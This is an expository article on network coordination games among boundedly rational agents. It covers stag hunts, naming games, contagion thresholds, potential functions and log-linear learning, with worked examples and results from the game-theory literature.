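# Network coordination games among boundedly rational agents: when bounded rationality produces coordination failure

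## The game, the network and four ways to fail

A network coordination game is a model of agents who do best when they act alike. Each agent picks one action, uses it with all its neighbours in a network, and gains from every neighbour who has picked the same. The agents may be people, firms, robots or programs, and a link means only that two agents deal with each other. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010), a survey of the economic literature, gives the example of text-editing software, where people care more about what their colleagues use than about what the rest of the world uses.

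Groups in such games often fail to reach the outcome that would benefit everyone, which economists call coordination failure. One plausible cause is bounded rationality, meaning that real agents look ahead badly, make mistakes, forget and misjudge one another. How much it contributes depends on the payoffs, the shape of the network and the type of failure.

### The stag hunt, for two and for many

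The standard example comes from a story of Rousseau's. Hunters who work together can bring down a stag. Any one of them can catch a hare alone, which is worth less but certain. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, put the story into one line of algebra. Write a_i = 1 if agent i hunts stag and a_i = 0 if it hunts hare. When i meets j, agent i receives

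a_i(a_j − θ)

where θ is the task difficulty. Agent i's payoffs are then:

| | j hunts stag | j hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| i hunts stag | 1 − θ | −θ |
| i hunts hare | 0 | 0 |

The hare has value, but its payoff is set to zero as a baseline, so every other payoff measures how much better or worse the agent does than with a guaranteed hare.

On a network, an agent adds up this payoff over all its neighbours. If agent i has d_i neighbours (its degree), its total is

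a_i × (number of neighbours hunting stag − θd_i).

Hunting hare still yields 0 whatever the others do. Hunting stag yields more than that exactly when the share of neighbours hunting stag is above θ. With five neighbours and θ = 0.7, a stag hunter gets 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 if three neighbours hunt stag and +0.5 if four do. An agent must choose the same action with every neighbour. Otherwise the network would split into separate two-player games, and its shape would not matter.

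In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own action. If everyone hunts stag, agent i earns d_i(1 − θ), which is positive whenever θ is below 1, and switching to hare would cut this to 0. If everyone hunts hare, agent i earns 0, and switching to stag alone would earn it −θd_i, which is negative whenever θ is above 0. So for any θ between 0 and 1, all stag and all hare are both Nash equilibria on every network. Outside that range there is no coordination problem. When θ is above 1, an agent does better hunting hare even if all its neighbors hunt stag, and when θ is below 0, it does better hunting stag even if none of them do.

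### The better equilibrium and the safer one

All stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it gives everyone the highest payoff. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action has the higher average payoff against a neighbour who is equally likely to play stag or hare. Against such a neighbour, stag yields ½ − θ on average and hare yields 0, so all stag is risk-dominant when θ is below ½ and all hare is risk-dominant when θ is above ½.

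When θ = 0.7, each agent earns 0.3 per link if everyone hunts stag and nothing if everyone hunts hare. Ten agents in a ring, each with two neighbours, would earn 0.6 apiece by hunting stag, or 6 in total. But stag loses 0.2 on average against a neighbour who is equally likely to choose either, and an agent must be more than 70 per cent confident that a neighbour will hunt stag before stag is the better choice. All hare is therefore risk-dominant, although every agent would be better off at all stag. At θ = 0.3, all stag is both risk-dominant and better for every agent. The two criteria conflict when θ is between ½ and 1, and in that range the game's potential, a single function that tracks every agent's gain from switching, is highest at all hare.

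John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced both criteria, held in 1988 that rational players of a stag hunt would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and settled on risk dominance. The choice depends on how sure a player can be of the others. Someone who knows that everyone else will go for the best outcome should do the same, but a player can't know this from the payoffs alone.

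### When no option is better

In many coordination problems, unlike the stag hunt, the options are equally good. It makes no difference which side of the road a country drives on, provided that everyone picks the same side. Baronchelli (2018), in *The emergence of consensus*, gives the example of the word "spam". When junk email appeared, people settled on that name even though no candidate was better than another. In a pure convention game of this kind, an agent gets, say, 1 for each neighbour it matches and 0 for each it does not. Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance can single out one of the options, because they are all equal.

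Researchers most often model this case with the naming game, whose rules Baronchelli (2017) gives in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*. Each agent starts with an empty inventory of names for one object. At each step, two neighbours are picked at random, one as speaker and one as hearer. The speaker draws a name at random from its inventory, or invents one if the inventory is empty. If the hearer already has that name, the encounter is a success, and both agents delete every other name they hold. If not, the encounter is a failure, and the hearer adds the name to its inventory.

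Suppose a hearer knows only "dax" and a speaker says "wug". The hearer now holds both names. If the next speaker also says "wug", the hearer drops "dax"; if the next speaker says "dax", the hearer drops "wug". An agent therefore needs at least two encounters to switch names, which lets neighbouring agents build up a local agreement that a single stray encounter cannot undo. The agents do not calculate payoffs, but on a finite connected network they end up with one shared name, given enough time.

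### Mixed play, inefficient coordination, fragmentation and delay

Groups can fail at these games in four ways.

Mixed play means that neighbours choose different actions. For example, four agents might sit at the corners of a square, with stag and hare alternating around it. Each agent's neighbours are the two at the adjacent corners. At θ = 0.7 each stag hunter has two hare-hunting neighbours and earns −1.4, so it would gain by switching to hare. Each hare hunter has two stag-hunting neighbours and would earn 0.6 by switching to stag.

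In inefficient coordination, everyone matches, but on the worse option. If all four corners hunt hare, each earns 0, when each could have earned 0.6 if all had hunted stag. An agent who switches to stag alone earns −1.4, and two adjacent agents who switch together earn −0.4 each. Every agent is better off only if all four switch.

Fragmentation occurs when agents agree within their groups but the groups hold different conventions. For example, two triangles of agents might be joined by one link in a game where the options are equally good, with one triangle saying "dax" and the other "wug". Each agent at the join matches two of its three neighbours and would match only one if it switched, so neither switches. A stag hunt can also stay fragmented. This happens if θ = 0.7 and one link joins two groups of four, each fully linked inside, with one group hunting stag and the other hare. The stag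 hunter at the join has three stag hunters among its four neighbours, or 75 per cent, which is enough for it to keep hunting stag. The hare hunter at the join has only one stag hunter among its four neighbours, which is too few for it to switch. If the groups were triangles, only two of the stag hunter's three neighbours would hunt stag, so its group would begin to abandon stag.

Delay differs from the other failures because the group would eventually reach the good outcome, but not in useful time. Suppose eleven agents are all neighbours of one another and θ = 0.35, so that all stag is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. They start at all hare, respond to what they see, and play the wrong action by mistake one time in twenty. An agent switches to stag on purpose only after at least four of its ten neighbours have erred in the same round. The chance of this is about one in a thousand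 per agent per round, so the group will not wait very long. With 101 agents, the same step takes 36 simultaneous errors among 100 neighbours, and the chance falls to roughly one in 10²¹. Weidenholzer counts this among the main drawbacks of models in which everyone interacts with everyone, since the long-run prediction may be correct but no large population would last long enough to reach it.

Saying that a change "improves coordination" therefore means little without specifying which failure it reduces, since reducing one can worsen another. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) paid people in groups of 24 for giving a pictured face the same name as their partner did. Some groups sat on a ring-like lattice where each person had four neighbours, and in others anyone could meet anyone. The lattice reduced mixed play early on but left the groups fragmented.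 Some lattice groups were matching in half of their encounters as early as round 4, while people in the fully mixed groups matched less often at the beginning, so a count of early mismatches would have favoured the lattice. By round 25 the lattice groups were still matching in less than 75 per cent of encounters, and on average only a third of the players used their group's most popular name. Every fully mixed group had agreed on one name by about round 22.

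The stag hunt has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues prove that, when agents choose noisily, extra links raise the long-run probability that the whole network is at the risk-dominant equilibrium. At θ = 0.3 that equilibrium is all stag, so extra links only help. At θ = 0.7 it is all hare, so extra links reduce mixed play but make inefficient coordination more likely. If coordination means only that everyone does the same thing, extra links improve it in both cases.

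### Bounded rationality

In economic theory, a perfectly rational agent has complete information about its options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the ability to work out which is best, however hard the problem. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon proposed replacing this "global rationality" with a kind that fits the information and computing power that organisms actually have. He coined the term "bounded rationality" in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

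In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it, instead of comparing all possible offers as the textbook seller does. Another example is chess, where sixteen moves from the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon analysed two middle-game positions with fewer than 100 lines of play each by searching only for outcomes that were clearly won. In the Nobel lecture *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) remarked that the economist Gary Becker would call such behaviour irrational. But the seller and the chess player pursue their goals sensibly with limited means.

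Simon mostly considered single decision-makers. In a coordination game, the hardest thing to predict is other people, and Simon's late restatement, *Bounded rationality in social science* (2000), lists uncertainty about how other actors may respond among the limits on a person's rationality. Four limits matter most on networks.

An agent without foresight chooses its best response, the action with the highest payoff given what its neighbours are doing now. Weidenholzer calls this myopic best reply. Such an agent won't accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Suppose two agents are both hunting hare at θ = 0.7. If one switched to stag and the other followed a round later, the first would lose 0.7 once and then gain 0.3 in every round, and would be ahead by the third round of hunting stag together. A myopic agent never makes this switch, because it considers only the immediate loss of 0.7.

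Noisy choice means the agent does not always take the action that looks best. In the simplest models it errs with a small fixed probability. Under the logit rule, an error is less likely the more payoff the agent would lose by making it. The noise can represent slips, experiments, or newcomers who do not yet know how things are done.

Limited memory restricts what an agent can learn from. The agent may remember only its last few encounters, keep a short list of names as in the naming game, or know nothing about the payoffs and copy whichever neighbour seems to be doing well.

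The remaining limit is shallow reasoning about others. A hunter may assume that its neighbours choose by coin flip, or that they reason only one step, each expecting its own neighbours to choose by coin flip. Either assumption leads the hunter to choose hare at θ = 0.7.

Most models combine these limits. The agents in the example of delay both lacked foresight and made mistakes.

### What perfect rationality leaves open

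All stag and all hare are both equilibria for agents of any intelligence. This follows from the payoffs and the definition of a Nash equilibrium, and does not depend on any of the four limits. Two perfectly rational agents who each expect the other to hunt hare will both hunt hare, and both expectations will be correct. Game theorists have tried to strengthen the definition to rule out bad equilibria, but Weidenholzer notes that no such refinement can rule out a strict Nash equilibrium, in which any agent who deviates alone does worse. All hare is strict when θ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The fragmented network of two groups of four is also an equilibrium, so perfectly rational agents can get stuck with two conventions.

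Players can mismatch even in equilibrium, because the two-player stag hunt has a further equilibrium in which each player hunts stag with probability θ. Each is indifferent between stag and hare, so neither has a reason to change. At θ = 0.7 the two choose different animals 42 per cent of the time, and each earns 0 on average, the same as from always hunting hare.

So neither the existence of a bad equilibrium nor the fact that a group is in one is evidence of bounded rationality. The evidence has to come from comparing whether agents with a particular limit end up in the bad state more often, or stay there longer, than agents without it. That comparison requires an account of how agents move from one state to another, which the definition of equilibrium doesn't include. Models of bounded rationality provide one by specifying a starting state and a rule for how agents revise their actions,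 then tracing what happens.

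## Best responses without foresight: when a convention spreads and when it stalls

The simplest agents without foresight always play their best response and never make errors. Whether they coordinate depends on their initial actions, the order in which they move and the shape of the network.

### Every switch raises the potential

Suppose that agents revise one at a time. Write a for the list of everyone's actions (1 for stag, 0 for hare) and A for the table of links, which has a 1 in row i and column j if i and j are neighbours and a 0 if they are not. The potential is

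Φ(a) = ½aᵀAa − θ1ᵀAa

where 1ᵀ is a row of ones. (Wang and colleagues add a constant, which makes no difference here.) The first term counts the links between two stag hunters, with the ½ correcting for the fact that the table lists every link twice. The second term adds up the degrees of all the stag hunters and multiplies the total by θ. In words,

Φ = (links between two stag hunters) − θ × (total degree of the stag hunters).

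Now let agent i switch from hare to stag. It has d_i neighbours, of whom s_i hunt stag. The first count rises by s_i, because i's links to those neighbours now join two stag hunters, and the total degree rises by d_i. So Φ changes by

s_i − θd_i

which is exactly what agent i gains by the switch. Switching from stag to hare reverses the sign of both.

An agent switches only when it gains, so every switch raises Φ and the process can never return to a state it has left. A finite network has finitely many states, so the switching must stop, and it stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by switching alone. At θ = 0.7, every gain is at least 0.1 and Φ always lies between −0.7 times the number of links and 0, so the total number of switches is at most seven times the number of links.

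The stopping point need not be the highest one. Rearranging the terms gives

Φ = (½ − θ) × (total degree of the stag hunters) − ½ × (links between a stag hunter and a hare hunter).

In a connected network the mismatched links disappear only when everyone does the same thing, so Φ is highest at all stag when θ is below ½ and at all hare when θ is above it. But best response only ever raises Φ, so it can stop at a local maximum below the highest one. Take the two groups of four from the previous section, joined by one link at θ = 0.7, with one group hunting stag and the other hare. The stag group has 6 internal links and a total degree of 13, so Φ = 6 − 9.1 = −3.1, against 0 at all hare. If the stag hunter at the join switched to hare, Φ would fall to −3.3. Its three companions would then each gain by following, and Φ would rise to −3.2, −2.1 and finally 0. But the first switch would lower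 that hunter's payoff by 0.2, so it never happens, and in this case the stag group keeps the better convention.

*Equilibria and Efficiency Loss in Games on Networks* (Davis, Goldman and colleagues, 2011) gives an exact limit on how much agents can lose by settling in a bad equilibrium, for games in which a match has a positive payoff and a mismatch has none. If the options have payoffs v₁ up to v_k, with v_k the largest, the best outcome is worth at most v_k(1/v₁ + … + 1/v_k) times the worst equilibrium, and some network reaches that limit. With two options worth 1 and 2, the ratio can reach 3, whereas it would be only 2 if everyone had settled on the inferior option.

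Best responses can stall at a mix of two options that leaves everyone worse off than if all agents chose the same one, even the inferior one. Suppose six agents are split into two groups of three, and each agent is linked to all three agents in the other group. An agent earns 1 for each neighbor who shares its choice of the inferior option, or 2 for each who shares its choice of the better one. If two agents in each group choose the inferior option and one chooses the better one, everyone earns 2, and nobody can earn more by switching alone. Each agent would earn 3 if all chose the inferior option and 6 if all chose the better one.

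### The order of moves

The same starting state can lead to different equilibria. Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, gives an example with six agents and links 1–6, 6–2, 2–3, 2–4 and 4–5. The payoffs differ from those of the stag hunt, but the decision rule is the same as in a stag hunt with θ = 0.6. At the start, agents 2, 4, 5 and 6 hunt stag, and agents 1 and 3 hunt hare. Agents 1 and 3 each have one neighbour, who hunts stag, so both would gain by switching to stag. Only half of agent 6's neighbours hunt stag, which is below θ, so it would gain by switching to hare.

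The order of moves alone determines which outcome the agents reach. If agent 1 moves first, agent 6 has two stag-hunting neighbours and no longer wants to switch to hare. Agent 3 then switches to stag, and everyone hunts stag, which is the best outcome. If agent 6 moves first and agent 2 second, agents 4 and 5 follow, and everyone hunts hare, which is the worst. If agent 6 moves first and agent 3 second, agent 2 still has two stag hunters among its three neighbours and keeps hunting stag. The process then stops, with agents 2, 3, 4 and 5 hunting stag and agents 1 and 6 hunting hare.

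For any network of this kind, Neary shows how to find the range of equilibria that different orders of switching can reach. If only hare hunters switch until none of them wants to, and then only stag hunters switch, play reaches the equilibrium with the most stag hunting. The opposite order reaches the equilibrium with the least. No other order leads outside this range, and each best response either narrows it or leaves it unchanged. In the example, all stag is the only possible outcome once agent 1 has moved.

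If every agent starts by playing hare, myopic best response leads to the game's lowest equilibrium, which *Network Threshold Games* (2024) describes as the outcome when coordination problems are as severe as possible.

### Everyone moving at once

Best response can fail to settle if agents revise simultaneously. Suppose two neighbours start with one hunting stag and the other hare. Each copies the other's current action, so they swap actions every round, forever. If only one of them had moved, they would have matched. The potential Φ rises when one agent switches and the rest hold still, but here both switch, and Φ stays at −θ. Thinking one step further does not help if both do it, because each expects the other to switch and keeps its own action, so they stay mismatched.

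Long-run behavior is no more complex on larger networks than it is for this pair. Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012), in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks*, prove that agents who best respond simultaneously on any finite network eventually either stop changing actions or cycle between two states, even if their thresholds differ. Each agent then either keeps one action or switches every round. The number of rounds before agents reach this pattern grows at most with the square of the number of agents, and on a tree it never exceeds the number of agents. Equally short-sighted agents who take turns never cycle, so the cycling results from moving simultaneously.

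Predicting the end state is much harder than showing that one exists. Adam and colleagues prove that deciding whether the process can reach a given state is NP-complete and that counting the possible end states is #P-complete, so no known method does either quickly on all large networks. On a ring of n agents, the number of end states ranges from 2 to 2^(n/3), depending on the agents' thresholds.

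### Contagion and cohesive groups

That question is whether a small group can convert a population of any size. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, considers infinitely many agents, each with a limited number of neighbours. All start at one action except a finite group, which starts at the other. Morris's q, the share of neighbours an agent needs before it adopts the new action, equals θ when that action is stag. A network's contagion threshold, ξ, is the largest θ at which some finite group of stag hunters can bring everyone else to stag through best responses alone. A high ξ means that stag spreads easily.

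The spread stops at a group whose members mostly deal with one another. Morris calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of its neighbours inside the group. An example in Morris (1997), an earlier version of *Contagion*, has families of four in which each agent is linked to the other three members and one outsider, so every family is ¾-cohesive. If a whole family hunts hare, at most one in four of each member's neighbours hunts stag, so at any θ above ¼ the family never switches, whatever everyone else does. In general, a hare-hunting group holds out if it is more than (1 − θ)-cohesive. Morris proves that such groups are the only obstacle. Stag cannot spread from any finite starting group if and only if, for each possible starting group, the remaining agents include a large enough group of this kind.

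To find the contagion threshold of a regular network, one looks for the most cohesive group that a finite set of stag hunters cannot break up.

| Network | Neighbours per agent | Blocking group | Share of neighbours inside, for a member at the edge | Contagion threshold ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | everyone beyond some point | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Square grid | 4 | everyone above some row | 3/4 | 1/4 |
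| Square grid with diagonals | 8 | everyone above some row | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| Line of regions, m agents in each | m + 1 | every region beyond some point | m/(m + 1) | 1/(m + 1) |

On the line, two adjacent stag hunters are enough for stag to spread when θ is below ½. Each keeps hunting stag because the other does, the agents on either side join because one of their two neighbours hunts stag, and the stag group grows by two agents a round. On the square grid, an agent at the edge of the blocking group has three of its four neighbours inside the group, two in its own row and one behind it. Only the neighbour in front can be hunting stag, so stag cannot cross the border if θ is above ¼. At or below ¼, a single stag-hunting neighbour is enough to convert an agent, and stag spreads everywhere.

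With the diagonals added, the agent at the edge has two neighbours in its own row, three behind and three in front, so the threshold rises to 3/8 although each agent now has twice as many neighbours. To show that stag spreads at that level, Morris numbers the agents by their distance from a central point. At least three of the eight neighbours of any distant agent lie closer to the centre, so a large enough disc of stag hunters keeps growing. The threshold is 5/12 when agents interact with everyone within two steps in each direction, and it approaches ½ as that distance increases.

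In the line of regions, each agent is linked to the m − 1 others in its own region and to one agent in each of the two adjacent regions, so only one of its m + 1 neighbours lies across any given border. With regions of nine agents, stag therefore spreads only if θ is at most 1/10. Tighter local groups coordinate better internally, but it is harder for a better convention to spread into them.

### Why the threshold never exceeds one half

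Morris proves that no network of this kind has a contagion threshold above ½. The proof counts mismatched links, which are those between a stag hunter and a hare hunter. When θ is above ½, an agent switches to stag only if more than half of its neighbours already hunt stag. Its links to those neighbours then match, while its fewer links to hare hunters become mismatched, so each switch reduces the number of mismatched links by at least one. A finite starting group has finitely many links to the outside, and it can convert at most that many agents, however large the population.

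The limit of ½ depends on the population being very large compared with any agent's number of neighbours. In a star, where one hub is linked to 40 agents who have no other neighbours, a hub that keeps playing stag has just enough links to convert all 40, even at θ = 0.9.

For ordinary large networks, the result means that only the risk-dominant action can spread from a small group by best responses. At θ = 0.7, stag can't spread this way, even though it would make everyone better off. Hare can, because a stag hunter switches once more than 30 per cent of its neighbours hunt hare, and 0.3 is below the contagion threshold of some networks. On the line, two adjacent hare hunters would convert an infinite population of stag hunters. On the grid with diagonals, where the threshold is 0.375, a large enough starting group would do the same. On the plain grid, where the threshold is 0.25, neither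 action can displace the other. A network that spreads conventions easily will therefore spread the worse one as readily as the better one, provided the worse one is safer.

### Slow spread and overlapping neighbourhoods

The networks with thresholds near ½ all have what Morris calls low neighbour growth, meaning that the number of agents within k steps of a starting point grows slowly as k increases. Growth is slow when an agent's neighbours tend to be one another's neighbours, and exponential when they don't. Morris's example is the United States of the 1960s, which had about 200 million people with perhaps 500 acquaintances each. If no two people's circles overlapped, more than half the country would be within three steps of any given person. If everyone stood in a circle and knew the 250 people on either side, the typical distance would be 200,000 steps. Stanley Milgram estimated the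 actual distance experimentally at about five steps.

Slow growth in the number of agents within reach helps a convention to spread, because an agent adopts only after several of its neighbours have, and this is unlikely if the early adopters are scattered among unconnected agents. In a hierarchy where every agent has one superior and nine subordinates, a new action coming from the top reaches each agent only through its superior, one of its ten neighbours. The threshold is therefore 1/10, even though the number of agents within reach grows ninefold with each step.

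Morris shows that low neighbour growth brings the threshold close to ½ if, far from the starting group, agents also have roughly the same share of their neighbours nearer to it than they are. The plain grid has low growth but fails this second condition. The agents within a given number of steps form a diamond, and an agent on its side has two of four neighbours closer to the centre, but an agent at its corner has only one. Low growth is not strictly necessary for a high threshold. Suppose everyone on a line deals with the 50 nearest agents on each side and also belongs to a hierarchy in which everyone has two subordinates. The number of agents within reach then grows exponentially, but the threshold is still at least 50/103, or about 0.49, so a few long-range ties barely lower the threshold if most ties are local.

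Clustering is the tendency of an agent's neighbours to be neighbours of each other. According to *How Clustering Affects Epidemics in Random Networks* (2012), clustering in random networks lowers the contagion threshold when agents have few neighbours on average, which hinders the spread of a convention. When agents have more neighbours, clustering helps the convention spread.

### When two conventions coexist

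If neither stag nor hare can spread, the two may coexist on the network permanently. By the definition of cohesion, a state is an equilibrium exactly when the stag hunters form a θ-cohesive group and the hare hunters form a (1 − θ)-cohesive one. Morris shows that, with low neighbour growth, such a state exists for every θ between ξ and 1 − ξ. This range runs from ¼ to ¾ on the plain grid and from 3/8 to 5/8 on the grid with diagonals. On the line it is the single point ½, where an agent at the border has one neighbour of each kind and is indifferent.

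When the options are equally good, θ = ½, which always lies in the range. Pure convention games on networks with low neighbour growth can therefore always get stuck with the population split between conventions. Sparse random networks can also be divided, with each action played by a connected set of agents that makes up a positive fraction of the population (*Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks*, 2010).

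Whether a network ends up divided also depends on how the pioneers are spread out. Suppose that a small random share of the infinite population starts with stag, instead of one finite group. On the plain grid no finite group is more than ½-cohesive, so a pocket of hare hunters surrounded by stag hunters can switch to stag, starting at its corners. Morris cites a result by In Ho Lee and Ákos Valentinyi which suggests that stag would then take over the grid at any θ below ½, not just below ¼. Scattering the pioneers doesn't help stag spread on the line of regions, because an infinite population will always contain adjacent pairs of regions that start with nobody hunting stag, and each such pair is m/(m + 1)-cohesive on its own.

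### Two cliques and one link

In finite networks, the same test applies to both the group and the players outside it. According to *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017), a group can keep playing stag without it spreading if every member has at least a share θ of its neighbours inside the group and every outsider has less than that share of its neighbours in the group.

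The example of two linked groups of four extends to two linked cliques of m agents, where every agent is linked to everyone else in its clique. In each clique, the agent linked to the other clique has m − 1 neighbours in its own clique and one in the other. The stag clique keeps playing stag if θ is at most (m − 1)/m, and the hare clique keeps playing hare if θ is more than 1/m. The two conventions therefore coexist for θ between 1/3 and 2/3 in cliques of three, between 1/4 and 3/4 in cliques of four, and between 0.1 and 0.9 in cliques of ten.

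To convert the hare clique, enough of its members must commit to stag. *Optimal Targeting in Super-Modular Games* (2020) shows that a set of committed agents converts everyone if and only if no group among the others is more than (1 − θ)-cohesive. Checking this directly means examining every possible group, and the number of groups doubles with each extra agent. *Control and spread of contagion in networks with global effects* (Higgins and Sabarwal, 2023) gives a method that examines at most as many groups as there are uncommitted agents. It starts with θ at 1 and lets best responses run from the committed agents. Whenever they stall, it lowers θ just far enough for the most exposed holdout to switch, then lets best responses continue. The value of θ at which the last agent joins is the highest that these committed agents can overcome.

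With cliques of four, suppose first that only the stag clique is committed. The hare-clique agent at the join has one stag hunter among its four neighbours, so it switches only if θ is at most ¼. The other three then see one stag hunter among their three neighbours, and they follow. Committing one agent in the hare clique, away from the join, raises the limit to ½, and committing two such agents raises it to ¾. At θ = 0.7, then, two committed agents are needed inside the hare clique.

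Higgins and Sabarwal also let agents respond to the wider network, for instance through counts of likes or lists of trending topics. An agent adopts an action once the share of its neighbours doing so reaches θ(1 − αp), where p is the share of the rest of the network that has adopted and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the wider network's influence. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents in which a few have very many links. Without the wider influence (α = 0), more links per agent made it harder for a committed starting group of a given size to spread its action, because each member was a smaller part of anyone's neighbourhood. At full influence (α = 1), and with low or moderate connectivity, a starting group of 40 per cent converted everyone at every value of θ.

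The two cliques of four also show what foresight would be worth. At θ = 0.7, suppose two hare hunters away from the join switch to stag together and stay there, while the others best respond. In the first round each of the two has one stag hunter among three neighbours and earns −1.1. The agent at the join now has three stag hunters among four neighbours and switches, so in the second round the two earn −0.1 each. The last hare hunter follows, and from the third round on they earn 0.9. By the end of the fourth round each has earned 0.6 more than it would have by hunting hare, so agents who looked four rounds ahead would find the switch worthwhile. But foresight alone is not enough, because if only one of the two switches, only half of the join agent's neighbours hunt stag and nobody follows. Each of the two has to believe that the other will move, so they face a stag hunt themselves.

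## Noisy choice: how often imperfect agents end up coordinated

Agents who always best respond can get stuck permanently at a bad equilibrium. If agents sometimes err, a run of errors can move the group from any state to any other, so it never settles. The relevant measure is therefore the share of time the group spends in each state, and an exact formula gives that share for one standard model of error.

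### The logit rule

The model is log-linear learning. At each step, one agent, picked uniformly at random, chooses again while all other agents keep their actions. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × payoff), where the payoff is what the action would earn against its neighbours' current actions. This is the logit rule, and β is the rationality parameter.

In the stag hunt, hare pays 0. If s of an agent's K neighbours hunt stag, stag pays s − θK, so the agent picks stag with probability

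1 / (1 + exp(−β(s − θK))).

For an agent with two neighbours and θ = 0.3, the rule gives these chances of picking stag:

| Neighbours hunting stag | Gain from stag | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 50% | 23% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 50% | 69% | 98% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 50% | 94% | over 99.9% |

At β = 2, the agent wrongly picks hare 31 per cent of the time when the mistake lowers its payoff by 0.4, but only 6 per cent of the time when the loss is 1.4.

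The logit rule comes from psychologists who studied how people compare two lights or two sounds. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) explain in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that the simplest version makes the probability of a choice proportional to its payoff. That version fails when payoffs can be negative, as they are for a lone stag hunter, and its predictions change if one adds the same constant to every payoff. Using exponentials of the payoffs removes both problems. The logit rule also follows from assuming that a random disturbance, drawn from a particular distribution, shifts each payoff and that the agent picks whichever then looks larger. A small β means large disturbances. The disturbances may be mistakes or things the agent cares about but the modeller can't see.

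Since β multiplies payoffs, doubling all the payoffs has the same effect as doubling β. A value such as β = 2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the payoffs, and Goeree and colleagues see no general reason why a value that fits one experiment should fit another with different subjects and payments.

### Why the long run follows the potential

Lawrence Blume introduced log-linear choice into the study of games among neighbours in *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993), using mathematics from physics. Deriving the main result only requires comparing two states.

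Let x and y be states that differ only in the action of agent i, who hunts hare in x and stag in y. The neighbours of i do the same thing in both, so i faces the same two payoffs in both, U(hare) and U(stag). The group moves from x to y if chance picks i and i then picks stag, which has probability

(1/N) × exp(βU(stag)) / [exp(βU(hare)) + exp(βU(stag))].

The move back from y to x has the same probability with exp(βU(hare)) on top. Dividing one by the other leaves exp(β(U(stag) − U(hare))). The potential Φ changes by exactly what a single switching agent gains, so the ratio is also

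exp(β(Φ(y) − Φ(x))).

Now suppose that the group is in each state with a probability proportional to exp(βΦ). Then y is more probable than x by the same factor by which a move from x to y is likelier than a move back. The traffic in the two directions cancels. Every possible move changes one agent's action, so the traffic cancels everywhere and the probabilities stay as they are. No other distribution has this property, because the group can get from any state to any other. The stationary probability of a state a is therefore

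μ(a) = exp(βΦ(a)) / (the sum of exp(βΦ) over all states).

With noisy choice, the starting state does not affect how much time agents spend in each state in the long run. In the two groups of four joined by one link, with one group hunting stag and the other hare, best responders at θ = 0.3 stay divided forever. The divided state's potential is 3.1 below that of all stag, so at β = 2 noisy agents spend about one five-hundredth as much time in it as at all stag. Here errors fix a coordination failure that exact best responses would preserve. At θ = 0.7, the same errors tend to move the stag hunters to hare, the worse convention.

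*Population Games* (Blume, 1995) shows that under the logit rule, long-run moves between each pair of states are equally frequent in both directions if and only if the game has a potential. Every stag hunt on a network whose links run both ways has a potential. For games without a potential, *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) proves that a similar law holds approximately when β is small, with a relative error that shrinks with the square of β.

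### What survives as errors vanish

A state whose potential is D below the maximum is exp(−βD) times as probable as the state with the highest potential. As β goes to infinity, this factor goes to zero, and the probability of the highest-potential state, which is the risk-dominant equilibrium, goes to one. Blume shows that this limit does not depend on the network's shape. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, found that the same equilibrium is selected when agents err at a small fixed rate, regardless of how much payoff they lose by erring.

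The order of the two limits matters. If β is infinite from the start, agents best respond and can get stuck at any equilibrium. The selection result instead takes the long-run limit at a finite β, and only then raises β. The group also never comes to rest. In *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (1993), Blume points out that even with very little noise, large majorities for the other action will keep recurring, though they take up a smaller share of the time.

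Moderate noise can produce quite different behaviour from the limit in which noise vanishes. *Population Games* has an example with 100 players, each responding to the whole population, in which the risk-dominant action is the better choice once 40 per cent play it. Players err at a fixed rate, and their errors favour the other action. When the error rate is about 17 per cent, the long-run distribution has two peaks of roughly equal height, one with most players on each action. At 10 per cent, the peak at 93 players on the risk-dominant action is 20,000 times as high as the one at 2 players, so selection is very strong even though several players typically choose the other action at any given moment. At 1 per cent, the peak is at all 100 players, and the other convention has almost no probability.

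Agents can also reach the risk-dominant equilibrium without making any errors, if chance decides who moves first. Blume's 1993 paper on best responses describes a large square grid on which everyone hunts hare except one stag hunter. If θ is below ¼, one stag-hunting neighbour is enough to make an agent hunt stag, and the outcome depends on whether the lone stag hunter or one of its four neighbours revises first. If the stag hunter does, it switches to hare and stag dies out. If a neighbour does, it switches to stag, neither of the two ever switches back, and stag takes over the grid, so stag wins with probability 4/5.

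### Fourteen agents at finite β

Real agents don't have a β near infinity, and at any finite β there is some probability that agents choose different actions. Wang and colleagues study K-regular networks, in which every agent has K neighbours, and calculate the probability that the whole network is at the risk-dominant equilibrium for a fixed β. They prove that this probability increases with both β and K.

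In the formula, raising β multiplies each state's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its potential, so the best state, which has the highest potential, gains the most. For K, suppose that θ is below ½ and every agent gets one new link. The all-stag state gains (½ − θ)N in potential. A state with only m stag hunters gains at most (½ − θ)m, because at best the new links pair all its stag hunters with one another. The best state, all stag, therefore gains the most again. When N is odd, degrees must go up by two at a time, because an odd number of agents can't each have an odd number of links.

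Wang and colleagues also prove that the probability is at least

(1 / (1 + exp(−βK|½ − θ|)))^N.

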